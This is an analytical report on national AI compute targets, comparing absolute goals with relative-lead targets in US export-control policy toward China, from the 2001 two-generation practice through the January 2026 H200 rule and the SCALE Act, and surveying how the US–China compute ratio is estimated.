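# Relative-lead targets in national AI policy and their effect on escalation

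## Absolute and relative goals in AI policy

Governments set both absolute and relative goals for artificial intelligence (AI). An absolute goal is to have a certain amount of capability by a certain date. A relative goal is to lead a rival country, for example by having ten times its computing power or models that are some months ahead of its best. Both kinds of goal often concern compute, the computing power available for AI, which analysts usually measure as a country's stock of AI chips weighted by each chip's performance.

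The UK government set an absolute goal in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), promising to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations per second. Five weeks later, John Moolenaar, chair of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed a relative goal. In a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he asked the Commerce Department to limit China's total compute to 10 percent of America's.

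Britain can miss its target only through problems in its own programme, such as a lack of money, construction delays or chips that do not arrive. A building boom abroad might raise the price of chips, but it cannot change the number Britain has to reach. Under a ten-to-one target, a rival can change the number by expanding its own computing. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group paper by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published in December 2026, estimates what would follow if Washington strictly enforced its limits on chip sales, smuggling and rented computing. The American stock in 2030 would be 17 times what Chinese firms can use if China's own chip factories expand slowly, and 5 times if they expand fast. The same American policy would therefore comfortably exceed a ten-to-one target in the first case and reach only half of it in the second. Both figures rest on guesses about the output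 of Chinese factories, which no American official sets.

A state can also meet a ten-to-one target without installing any chips if its rival loses enough compute, and it may still have too little for its own laboratories and armed forces.

Britain's supercomputers are a small example of how a relative position can decline without an absolute loss. In November 2025 a survey of the world's supercomputers ranked Isambard-AI, in Bristol, 11th and Dawn, in Cambridge, 92nd. A year later they ranked 15th and 117th, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Neither machine had become slower, but others had overtaken them. If ministers had promised to keep a machine in the top twelve, they would have broken that promise even though the machines' capacity in exaFLOPS had not fallen.

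The European Union is also moving towards an absolute goal. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law of 3 June 2026, proposes to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to reach "the needed capacity" by 2035, meaning enough to fully meet the needs of European businesses and public administrations. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, still listed the law as a proposal.

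Both plans refer to international competition. The British roadmap has a passage on "a global race", and the Commission complains that three companies from outside the EU control over 70 percent of the European cloud market. Competition can motivate an absolute goal. The goal is still absolute if success is not measured against any other country's stock.

Absolute goals can also go out of date. Salmon cites a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis for the British government that the country's demand for AI compute will rise from 33–40 billion hours a year on a standard chip to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Demand would grow roughly thirtyfold, while the capacity of public machines is due to grow twentyfold, so Britain may reach its goal of 420 exaFLOPS and still have too little. But the goal would have become inadequate because of demand from Britain's own users, which a rival government cannot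 deliberately increase.

### Four forms of goal

A relative-lead target is a state's goal of being ahead of a rival, so the rival's progress alone can cause the state to miss it. Such targets can be ratios, lags or open-ended leads.

| Form of goal | Test of success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute goal | Own capability reaches a fixed level, whatever the rival has | 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 |
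| Ratio target | Own stock is at least *r* times the rival's | Ten times China's compute |
| Lag target | The rival trails by at least a set time or number of product generations | Models 18 months ahead, or chips two generations ahead |
| Open-ended lead | None: a larger lead is always better | As far ahead as possible |

A ratio target requires a count of both stocks, while a lag target requires a judgement about when the rival will reach the leader's current level, and informed people disagree widely about that. In Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, the former White House technology official David Edelman said that estimates of the American lead in models range from three to 18 months. A government that had promised an 18-month lead could not have said with any confidence whether it was keeping that promise.

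Jake Sullivan made an open-ended lead American policy in a 2022 speech as national security adviser. Because this goal sets no number, a government can't be embarrassed by missing it, but it also can never report that it has done enough. Officials often switch between these kinds of goal. Moolenaar's letter sets a ratio, the 10 percent ceiling, and also calls for an "ever-widening gap" in compute. The two are compatible if the gap means the difference in stocks. A country with 10 million chips against a rival's 1 million leads by 9 million, and if both stocks grow tenfold, it leads by 90 million at the same ratio. But if the gap means the ratio itself, ten to one must later become twenty to one, and the rival has no fixed ceiling it could accept.

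### Chips, their makers and their uses

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about four quadrillion calculations a second, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Britain's public target for 2030, 420 exaFLOPS, would take about 105,000 H100s, though the conversion is rough because chipmakers count calculations at different levels of precision. The same paper gives a figure of about 100,000 chips for a single site that the American company xAI ran in Memphis, so Britain's target is about as large as one company's cluster several years earlier. A state with an absolute goal can accept that, provided its researchers have what they need.

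Few companies can produce such chips. Nvidia, AMD and Google design them in the United States, and Huawei designs them in China. The American designers do not make their own; they send their plans to a contract manufacturer, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The main Chinese manufacturer is SMIC. The manufacturers depend in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, in which a laser strikes droplets of tin to produce light of very short wavelength. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. SMIC has nevertheless gone further with them than outside experts thought possible. In 2022, CSIS writes, it reached the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing by splitting each fine pattern into several simpler exposures.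 (Generations carry labels in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process.)

Because the supply chain is narrow, a government that can influence a few firms in California, Taiwan and the Netherlands can slow a rival's entire AI industry. This would not work for a technology that hundreds of firms could supply.

AI models need compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data until it performs well, which requires many chips wired closely together. CSIS estimates that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. By 2030, training a single frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may take millions. In inference, the trained model uses compute for every answer it gives, so the size of the chip stock limits how many people and programs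 can use the model at once.

A state could meet a ratio target for compute while missing a lag target for models. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, compares a country with little compute to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product, but not in great volume or alongside many others. RAND put the American compute advantage in spring 2025 at roughly ten to one, enough to run about ten times as many "AI employees" as China could, but expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year. CSIS counted chips without weighting them by performance, and projected 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. It also judged that China could gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs.

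Governments restrict this trade through export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods, software or services abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on AI chips. It sets thresholds for measures such as processing performance, the speed of the links between chips, and memory bandwidth. To sell a chip above the threshold to a controlled destination, a company must apply to BIS for a licence, which it can deny. American controls also restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment and to manufacturers such as TSMC, according to RAND. In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to American computing that Chinese developers rent in data centres abroad, which Rhodium Group calls a loophole in the earlier rules.

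### Outbuilding, denial and containment

Governments want a lead because they expect AI to increase military and economic power, and they do not want a rival to have more of either. Supporters of strict controls, including the AI company Anthropic, add that AI may soon build its own successors, which could make the leader impossible to catch. Rhodium Group notes that on this view, the United States can slow down for safety only if China does too.

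A state can keep a lead by adding to its own stock, which is outbuilding, or by preventing its rival from adding to its stock, which is denial. CSIS describes American strategy as combining the two, with export controls to restrict China's supply of compute and industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad to enlarge America's. Both raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute, but China experiences them quite differently. A Chinese laboratory loses chips it was about to receive when BIS refuses an export licence, but not when a data centre opens in Texas, though officials in Beijing may worry about what the data centre is for.

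Containment is a sustained policy of denial aimed at a rival's overall capability, not only at particular military uses. A government practises denial if it refuses to sell chips to a weapons institute, and containment if it refuses to sell them to anyone in the country once the national total reaches a certain level. Moolenaar's proposal leans towards containment, since he suggested that BIS could judge each licence by how much the chips would add to China's aggregate compute. He still favoured selling chips slightly better than China's own, to keep Chinese buyers dependent. A relative goal can encourage containment because a hospital's chips count the same as an army's in a ratio between national stocks. A government that relies on denial to maintain the ratio therefore has no reason, as far as the target goes, to spare the hospital.

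### Escalation and the central question

Escalation is an increase in rivalry that can take three forms. Each side may build faster, ordering more chips and power stations because the other has. A government may extend its controls to new goods or countries, and the target may respond by pushing its own industry towards self-reliance or cutting off exports. The most serious form is sabotage or armed force, such as a cyberattack that disables a data centre or a missile strike on one.

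Evidence of mild escalation does not necessarily support fears of the worst kinds, but writers on AI rivalry often conflate them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said on a podcast that export controls are slowing Chinese AI laboratories in the near term but give China's policymakers a strong incentive to respond over a longer period. Brookings describes that response as a drive for a fully self-reliant chip industry and more efficient use of compute. This is escalation through building and countermeasures, and none of it amounts to sabotage. Showing that it leads to sabotage would require separate evidence.

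The central questions about relative-lead targets are under what conditions they can be met only through denial, whether relying on denial then leads to escalation, and if so, what kind.

A state that aims to keep a ten-to-one lead in compute, and stands exactly at that ratio, must add ten units for every unit its rival adds. Whether it can do so depends on the ratio it has chosen, how fast the rival is building, and its own supply of chips, electricity and money. If it cannot build fast enough, and the rival neither stalls on its own nor agrees to a limit, the state can keep its lead only by denying the rival the means to build. Refusing to sell chips may not preserve the ratio, however, if the rival can make them at home.

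The second part is about how governments behave, and arithmetic cannot settle it. The rival may submit, adapt or retaliate. The leading state may also foresee retaliation and choose to miss its target rather than provoke it. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely do something close to this, taking a muddled path between strict controls and a transactional approach to China, partly because Washington fears Beijing's response.

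## The lead targets in American policy

For at least 25 years, American officials have said how far ahead of China they want to be in chips, mostly in interviews, speeches and letters. Only two of the best-known formulas became regulations. One set quotas on where companies could build data centres, and the other limits sales of individual chip models. Neither obliged the government to keep a given lead over China.

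### Two generations behind

The oldest target set a minimum lag for Chinese chip factories. In March 2001 two senior officials, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Defense Department, told congressional auditors that the government used export controls to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations behind the best commercial production. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office, records their account. A generation then meant one step down in feature size, the size of the components on a chip, and two generations came to about three or four years.

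The practice covered chipmaking machines and materials. When an American toolmaker applied to sell to a Chinese factory, officials could refuse the licence, or grant it with conditions such as a limit on the feature size of the chips the factory made. The limit moved as the technology advanced. A factory two generations behind would work at 0.25 microns while the world's best factories worked at 0.13, and could move to 0.18 once the best reached 0.09.

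According to GAO's figures, the government was already missing this target when the officials described it. In 1986 Chinese factories produced 5-micron features and American factories produced 1-micron features, a gap of seven to ten years. By 2001 the figures were 0.18 and 0.13 microns, a gap of one generation, or two years at most. The Defense Department thought GAO had overestimated China, and cited a RAND study. GAO replied that the study relied on industry data from 1997, while its own staff had collected data from the factories in 2001.

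Foreign companies had brought much of the technology to China. Five of the country's eight newest large chip plants began as joint ventures with partners such as Philips and NEC, and the other three relied entirely on foreign capital. American licensing officials reviewed applications worth nearly $1.6 billion between fiscal years 1997 and 2000 and denied only about half a percent by value.

When American officials did refuse a sale, a foreign competitor could take the order. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a research institute in Hebei a machine that can make chips for missiles and satellites. The institute bought an equivalent from the German company Aixtron. The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that exchange information on sensitive exports, but it was the only member that worried about China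 buying chipmaking equipment. The members also hadn't promised to block sales that another member had refused.

The regulations did not mention generations. They directed officials to approve most sales to China, consider each application individually, and hold back items that would contribute directly and significantly to military fields such as electronic warfare and air superiority. After reading a draft of GAO's report, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that the United States had a policy of keeping China two generations behind. But in the same comments, Commerce wrote that it limited "certain exports" of chipmaking equipment to two generations behind the state of the art, and that it had sometimes approved better equipment for American companies' subsidiaries in China. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association had told a congressional commission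 in January 2002 that the objective "is not being met, yet the controls remain". GAO kept its finding but distinguished more clearly between written policy and actual practice. That seems right, since officials, industry and Commerce's letter all describe the same practice.

The target was never written down, so officials did not have to explain why the government was missing it. Since 1987, Commerce had not completed a study of whether Chinese buyers could get the same equipment elsewhere. Neither Commerce nor Defense had assessed the combined effect of the approved sales. American officials in China had gone five years without checking how buyers were using the machines.

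A two-generation lead was also a doubtful measure of military safety. The F-22, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, ran on a processor with 0.8-micron features, and Chinese factories could already make chips at least four generations newer. So even if China had been kept two generations behind, it could have made chips good enough for an advanced fighter, though the defence experts GAO consulted thought it would struggle to turn them into working weapons.

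Six years later the gap had stopped closing but was still only half the size officials had wanted. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) put China's best manufacturer at 65 nanometres and American companies at 45, a difference of one generation. That comparison covered only the best factories. About 7 percent of the chips made in China were within a generation of the state of the art, and most were four to seven generations old. Whether the policy appeared to have succeeded therefore depended on whether an official looked at China's best factory or its whole industry.

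### "As large of a lead as possible"

In his September 2022 speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, Jake Sullivan said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. According to the White House text, he called the earlier approach a "longstanding premise" of export controls, which seems inconsistent with the three departments' denials 20 years before.

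Sullivan argued that computing, biotechnology and clean energy are "force multipliers", meaning that progress in them speeds up work in many other fields. He also said that the United States faced a competitor willing to spend almost without limit to overtake it. These are reasons to want a lead of more than two generations, but they do not show that a lead can never be large enough. Sullivan did not say what the country would gain by extending a nine-year lead to ten.

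Much of the speech was about outbuilding rivals, with measures including $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research and easier visas for scientists. But the sentence about the lead comes from a passage on export controls, and Sullivan went on to claim that those controls could do more than delay rivals. He said restrictions on Russia had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers and had shown that controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield.

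The speech had no legal force. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued new chip controls the following month and gave a narrower reason for them. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it wanted to stop certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. The goal in Sullivan's speech covered every use of an advanced chip, not only military ones, and was therefore much closer to containment.

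### Quotas on where companies build

The *Framework*, commonly called the diffusion rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country, with exceptions. BIS exempted small orders, for example, so buyers could order chips with the combined power of up to about 1,700 advanced processors without a licence, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

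Large companies from the United States and a list of close allies could apply for a trusted status called "universal validated end user", which allowed them to build data centres abroad within quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out these quotas. A company could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and these allies, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

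An American company that owned a million identical chips could install up to 500,000 of them abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could go to countries not on the list, with at most 70,000 in any one country. If the company installed 70,000 in each of three such countries, it could install another 40,000 in a fourth.

These percentages compared a company's chips in one place with all the chips it owned. China's stock did not count, so China could have doubled its compute without putting any company in breach. The quotas were therefore not relative-lead targets, although BIS adopted them to protect a lead. BIS reasoned that national security required American technological leadership and that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. The 50 percent quota was a compromise between building abroad and keeping most of the compute at home.

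The quotas never had any practical effect. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The text remained in the federal regulations for well over a year, although many people took the announcement for a repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, considered whether Commerce should have submitted the press release to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the decision not to enforce as a rule that Congress could review, but thought it too early to review a rescission that had not yet happened.

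The Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule at the end of 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). By then BIS had a different approach to diversion through third countries. Since 19 November it has required a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The summary of the new rule contains no percentages.

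### Half the world's compute, and the fourth-best chip

When Commerce abandoned the diffusion rule, it promised a simpler one that "ensures American AI dominance", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, also made dominance the goal. Dominance is an open-ended lead, since no official has said what share of chips or how many months ahead would qualify.

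Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to keep more than 50 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States, according to Moolenaar's letter of August 2025, published by the Select Committee on the CCP. This target compares compute on American territory with compute everywhere else, including allied countries. A data centre in France counts against it, even if an American company owns it. The target also sets no specific limit on China. If the United States had 51 percent of the world's compute, China could have 5 percent or 40. If the United States had 40 percent, China 4 and everyone else 56, the United States would have ten times China's compute and still miss the target. BIS never turned the target into a rule.

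The letter also criticises two rules for choosing which chips to sell China, both based on America's own products. One is to sell "our fourth best chip", and the other is to sell a chip with half the performance of the leading edge. The fourth-best rule is a lag target measured in products. Like the old sliding scale, it lets China buy better chips whenever American companies release new ones, regardless of what Chinese factories can make. It is also easy to manipulate, because a company could turn its best chip into its fourth best by releasing three slightly improved versions.

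Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The half-performance formula would therefore let Chinese customers buy chips two and a half to four times as powerful as Huawei's best.

A figure of 18 months also appears in the debate, but in the main bill that contains it, the figure is the minimum length of a ban. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is Nvidia's generation after the H200, the chip BIS was still licensing for China case by case. A ban of fixed length does not ensure a lag of the same length, because Chinese companies might make a comparable chip before the ban ends or still be several years away when it does.

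The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal lists the AI Overwatch Act among those chip bills.

### Moolenaar's 10 percent cap

Moolenaar objected to the fourth-best chip as a limit because it was tied to American technology. He proposed a rolling technical threshold based on what China could make for itself. Every year the intelligence agencies would assess the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could produce "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would then allow American companies to sell China chips that were at most marginally better. The threshold would use measurements that BIS already takes for its chip controls.

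A threshold for individual chips does not limit how many can be sold, and Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". To prevent this, he proposed limiting China's total compute to 10 percent of America's, counting both the chips China produces and those it buys from abroad. If China approached that ceiling, BIS could refuse further licences, even for chips below the threshold.

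Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute, so the ceiling for China is 100. If Chinese factories have supplied 40, American companies may sell China 60. If the factories supply 90, American companies may sell only 10. Once the factories supply more than 100, China exceeds the ceiling without importing anything, and BIS cannot bring the total down by refusing licences. The cap is therefore a true ratio target. Moolenaar relied on controls on chipmaking equipment to keep Chinese production down, and expected them to widen America's advantage.

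Moolenaar believed there was plenty of room under his ceiling in 2025. According to the letter, Commerce expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, while American companies were deploying about 14 million chips. But 14 million is close to CSIS's projection for the entire American stock at the end of 2025, so Moolenaar may have been comparing a year of Chinese output with several years of American purchases. CSIS's estimate for China, 4.6 million chips of all origins, would already have been about three times his ceiling.

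The letter, which did not bind Commerce, would have allowed Chinese customers to rent American chips online up to the same technical threshold. Cloud companies would have had to check who their customers were, log each job, and stop Chinese users from attempting to train frontier models. American firms would have had priority over Chinese ones when chips were scarce.

### The January 2026 rule

Five months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule with a much looser ratio. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. Until January, BIS reviewed applications to sell these chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip is below set limits for processing performance and memory bandwidth and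 the exporter meets a list of conditions.

For each chip model, the main numerical condition caps the total processing performance exported to China and Macau at half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts both totals from the model's first commercial shipment. If American customers have received a million units of a model, China and Macau may together receive up to 500,000.

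This gives America at least a two-to-one advantage in licensed sales of that model. It does not guarantee two to one overall, because Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and China's existing stock are not counted. But American companies can also buy newer models that China cannot, so the real advantage in American chips should be larger. The number of H200s that China may receive depends on American purchases, so it stops rising once American customers stop buying the H200 in favor of a newer model.

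The percentage is a limit on exports, so Chinese progress cannot breach it. Huawei could triple its output without changing the number of H200s that Nvidia may sell. BIS chose the percentage partly with a lead in mind. It wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed America's "capabilities or supply capacity", which is a very modest lead compared with ten to one.

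Other conditions protect American buyers and are meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exporters must meet every condition, including the 50 percent limit, to get a licence on these terms, so that limit is the only one of these ratios to have had practical legal effect. BIS may still refuse a sale that satisfies every condition.

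### The SCALE Act

On 15 April 2026 Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8306, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, which would write the proposal in his letter into law with a tighter ceiling. The bill would require Commerce to publish measurements of Chinese AI hardware and to set a new export limit at least once a year.

The limit for an individual chip would be 110 percent of the performance of China's best chip. Only chips in sustained production, not prototypes, would count, and only if volumes were large enough to meet at least a quarter of annual demand in China and the other countries the bill covers, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. If Feith's figures still held, 110 percent of Huawei's best would be about 14 to 22 percent of the performance of Nvidia's best, and less if Huawei could not make its best chip in sufficient volume. An H200, only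 one generation behind Blackwell, would probably exceed the limit.

The bill would also create a presumption of denial for any sale that took the adversaries' total above 5 percent of the AI hardware in the United States, a ratio target of twenty to one. Moolenaar's letter had asked for ten to one against China alone, while the bill counts several countries together and includes the computing they rent elsewhere. The American total includes only hardware inside the United States, so an American data centre in Norway would not count.

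Chinese progress would therefore have opposite effects on the two limits. If Huawei doubled the performance of its mass-produced chip, American companies could sell chips twice as good. But if Huawei doubled its output, American companies could sell fewer chips, and possibly none.

The 5 percent ceiling would probably decide most cases. RAND estimated the ratio for spring 2025 at roughly ten to one, which put China at about 10 percent, twice the ceiling. Rhodium Group's most favourable projection for 2030 was 17 to one, or about 6 percent, still above the ceiling. On those estimates, BIS would presume against every licence from the first year, and the 110 percent allowance would seldom matter.

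The ceiling is hard to reconcile with another aim of the bill, holding back China's chip industry by "crowding out" its products with American ones, because American companies would need to sell in large volumes to do that. The rule on mass production has a similar flaw. If no Chinese chip could meet a quarter of demand, Commerce would have to refuse all exports, and China's weakest manufacturers would face no legal American competition until they had grown. Moolenaar wants China both dependent on American chips and short of them. A small, steady supply might achieve some of each, but at 5 percent the bill favors shortage almost entirely.

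In the Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), Moolenaar presented the bill as a predictable system that would prevent rivals from reaching parity. Parity is a ratio of one to one, and neither the bill nor the announcement explains why preventing it requires twenty to one. By June the bill had no co-sponsors and the House had taken no further action, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026).

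### Which goals allowed sales

| Formula | Form | Yardstick | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generations behind (in use by 2001) | Lag target | Chinese factories against the commercial state of the art | Unwritten licensing practice, abandoned by 2022 |
| As large a lead as possible (Sullivan, 2022) | Open-ended lead | None | Speech |
| Diffusion rule quotas (January 2025) | Limits on location: 50, 25 and 7 percent | A company's chips in one place against all its chips | Regulation that Commerce never enforced and later repealed |
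| Over half of world compute (Lutnick, 2025) | Ratio target | The United States against all other countries combined | Stated aim |
| Dominance (AI Action Plan, 2025) | Open-ended lead | None | Policy statement |
| Fourth-best chip (2025) | Lag target in products | America's own product range | No rule |
| 10 percent cap (Moolenaar, August 2025) | Ratio target, ten to one | China's total compute, home-made chips included, against America's | Proposal in a letter |
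| 50 percent per model (January 2026) | Limit on exports | Sales to China against American purchases of the same model | Regulation in force |
| SCALE Act (April 2026) | Ratio target, twenty to one, plus a 110 percent limit per chip | Adversaries' hardware against hardware in the United States; China's best mass-produced chip | Bill |
| 18-month ban (AI Overwatch Act, 2026) | Fixed period | The calendar | Bill |

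The two-generation practice gave licensing officials a reason to approve sales. If a Chinese factory would still be three generations behind after buying an American company's machine, the sale was consistent with the target, and the company could expect to make it. Sullivan's formula removed that reason by calling for as large a lead as possible. Any sale that helps a Chinese chipmaker or AI laboratory reduces the lead, so an official can no longer defend a licence by pointing out that China will remain well behind.

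When BIS restricted remote access to American chips in November 2026, Moolenaar said that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would protect America's lead in the AI race, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He did not say how large the lead was or how much of it the rule would preserve.

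But an open-ended goal does not force a government to refuse exports. In January 2026 BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" in the same rule that made it easier to sell H200s to China. An administration can argue that exports enlarge the lead by earning money for American chip companies and keeping Chinese developers dependent on them. Because the goal has no number, neither Moolenaar nor BIS can show that the other has misread it. The earlier lag target was specific enough for the chip industry to complain in 2002 that the government was missing it.

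## How the lead is measured

A government can keep to a target ratio or lag only if someone can measure its lead. Published estimates of the American lead over China range from three to one to more than twenty to one. CSIS projects that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (April 2026) estimates the American advantage in compute at between 9 and 12 to one. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimates that Huawei produces about 5 percent as much computing power a year as Nvidia, a ratio of about twenty to one.

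These figures can all be correct because CSIS counted chips, AI Frontiers weighted them by performance, and McGuire compared the yearly output of two companies.

### Number and performance

Counting chips makes the country with weaker chips look stronger than it is. Of the 4.6 million chips CSIS expected China to have, about 1.9 million were H20s and B20s, weaker models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an H20 has about 15 percent of the processing power of an H200. The count was also a forecast. CSIS assumed Nvidia would keep delivering these chips, but H20 sales stopped in April 2025, after China had bought about 1.5 million.

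The research organisation Epoch AI corrects for differences in chip quality by converting every chip into "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (*AI Chip Owners*). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

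Epoch AI's newest national figures date from October 2026 and rely on customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72 percent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, so the lead is about seven to one. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to Taiwanese reporter 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The same data give China about 18 percent of the world's chips by number, so weighting by performance cuts its share almost in half. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

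Other estimates from the same autumn are similar. Avi Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. Inference is often limited by how fast a chip can read data from memory, and the H20 has unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for answering users' requests. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but an estimate of how many people China's models can serve might need to count each H20 as one H100.

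The measure overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. On paper, the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has about 77 percent of an H100's processing power. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put its performance at 60 percent of an H100's. Huawei's software is part of the problem. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

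### Rented, smuggled and worn-out chips

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is and however they got it.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

ChinaTalk is 90 percent confident that the total is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the needs of China's AI models, also came to about 2.8 million. For comparison, Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

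Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in the count of China's compute. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance. Oracle's chips there count as American if sorted by owner, Malaysian if sorted by location, and Chinese if sorted by user. If the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents, about three quarters of the world's stock, it leads China by a little over five to one when rented chips count as Chinese and by a little over eight to one when they do not. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. BIS has since extended its licensing to such rentals, so ChinaTalk's figure may already be too high.

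The number of chips smuggled into China also has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods. The first starts with chips that indictments and press investigations reported missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The researchers then guessed that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected (their median), based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Together, the methods give a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips are about a third of the compute inside China, and at the top of the range they are more than half.

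Trade statistics also point to a large flow of servers into China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

Wear probably matters less. ChinaTalk did not deduct chips that have burned out, but the chips China bought legally before the October 2023 controls amount to only about 218,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of the compute inside the country. Even if all of them had failed, the ratio would change only slightly. Smuggled chips may be less reliable, since Nvidia does not service them. Worldwide, most chips are too new to have worn out. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate,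 about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old.

### Yearly output

McGuire's 5 percent figure is based on a deliberately high assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025. Under his middle assumption of 400,000 chips, Huawei would produce less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and he expects this to fall to 1 percent by 2027.
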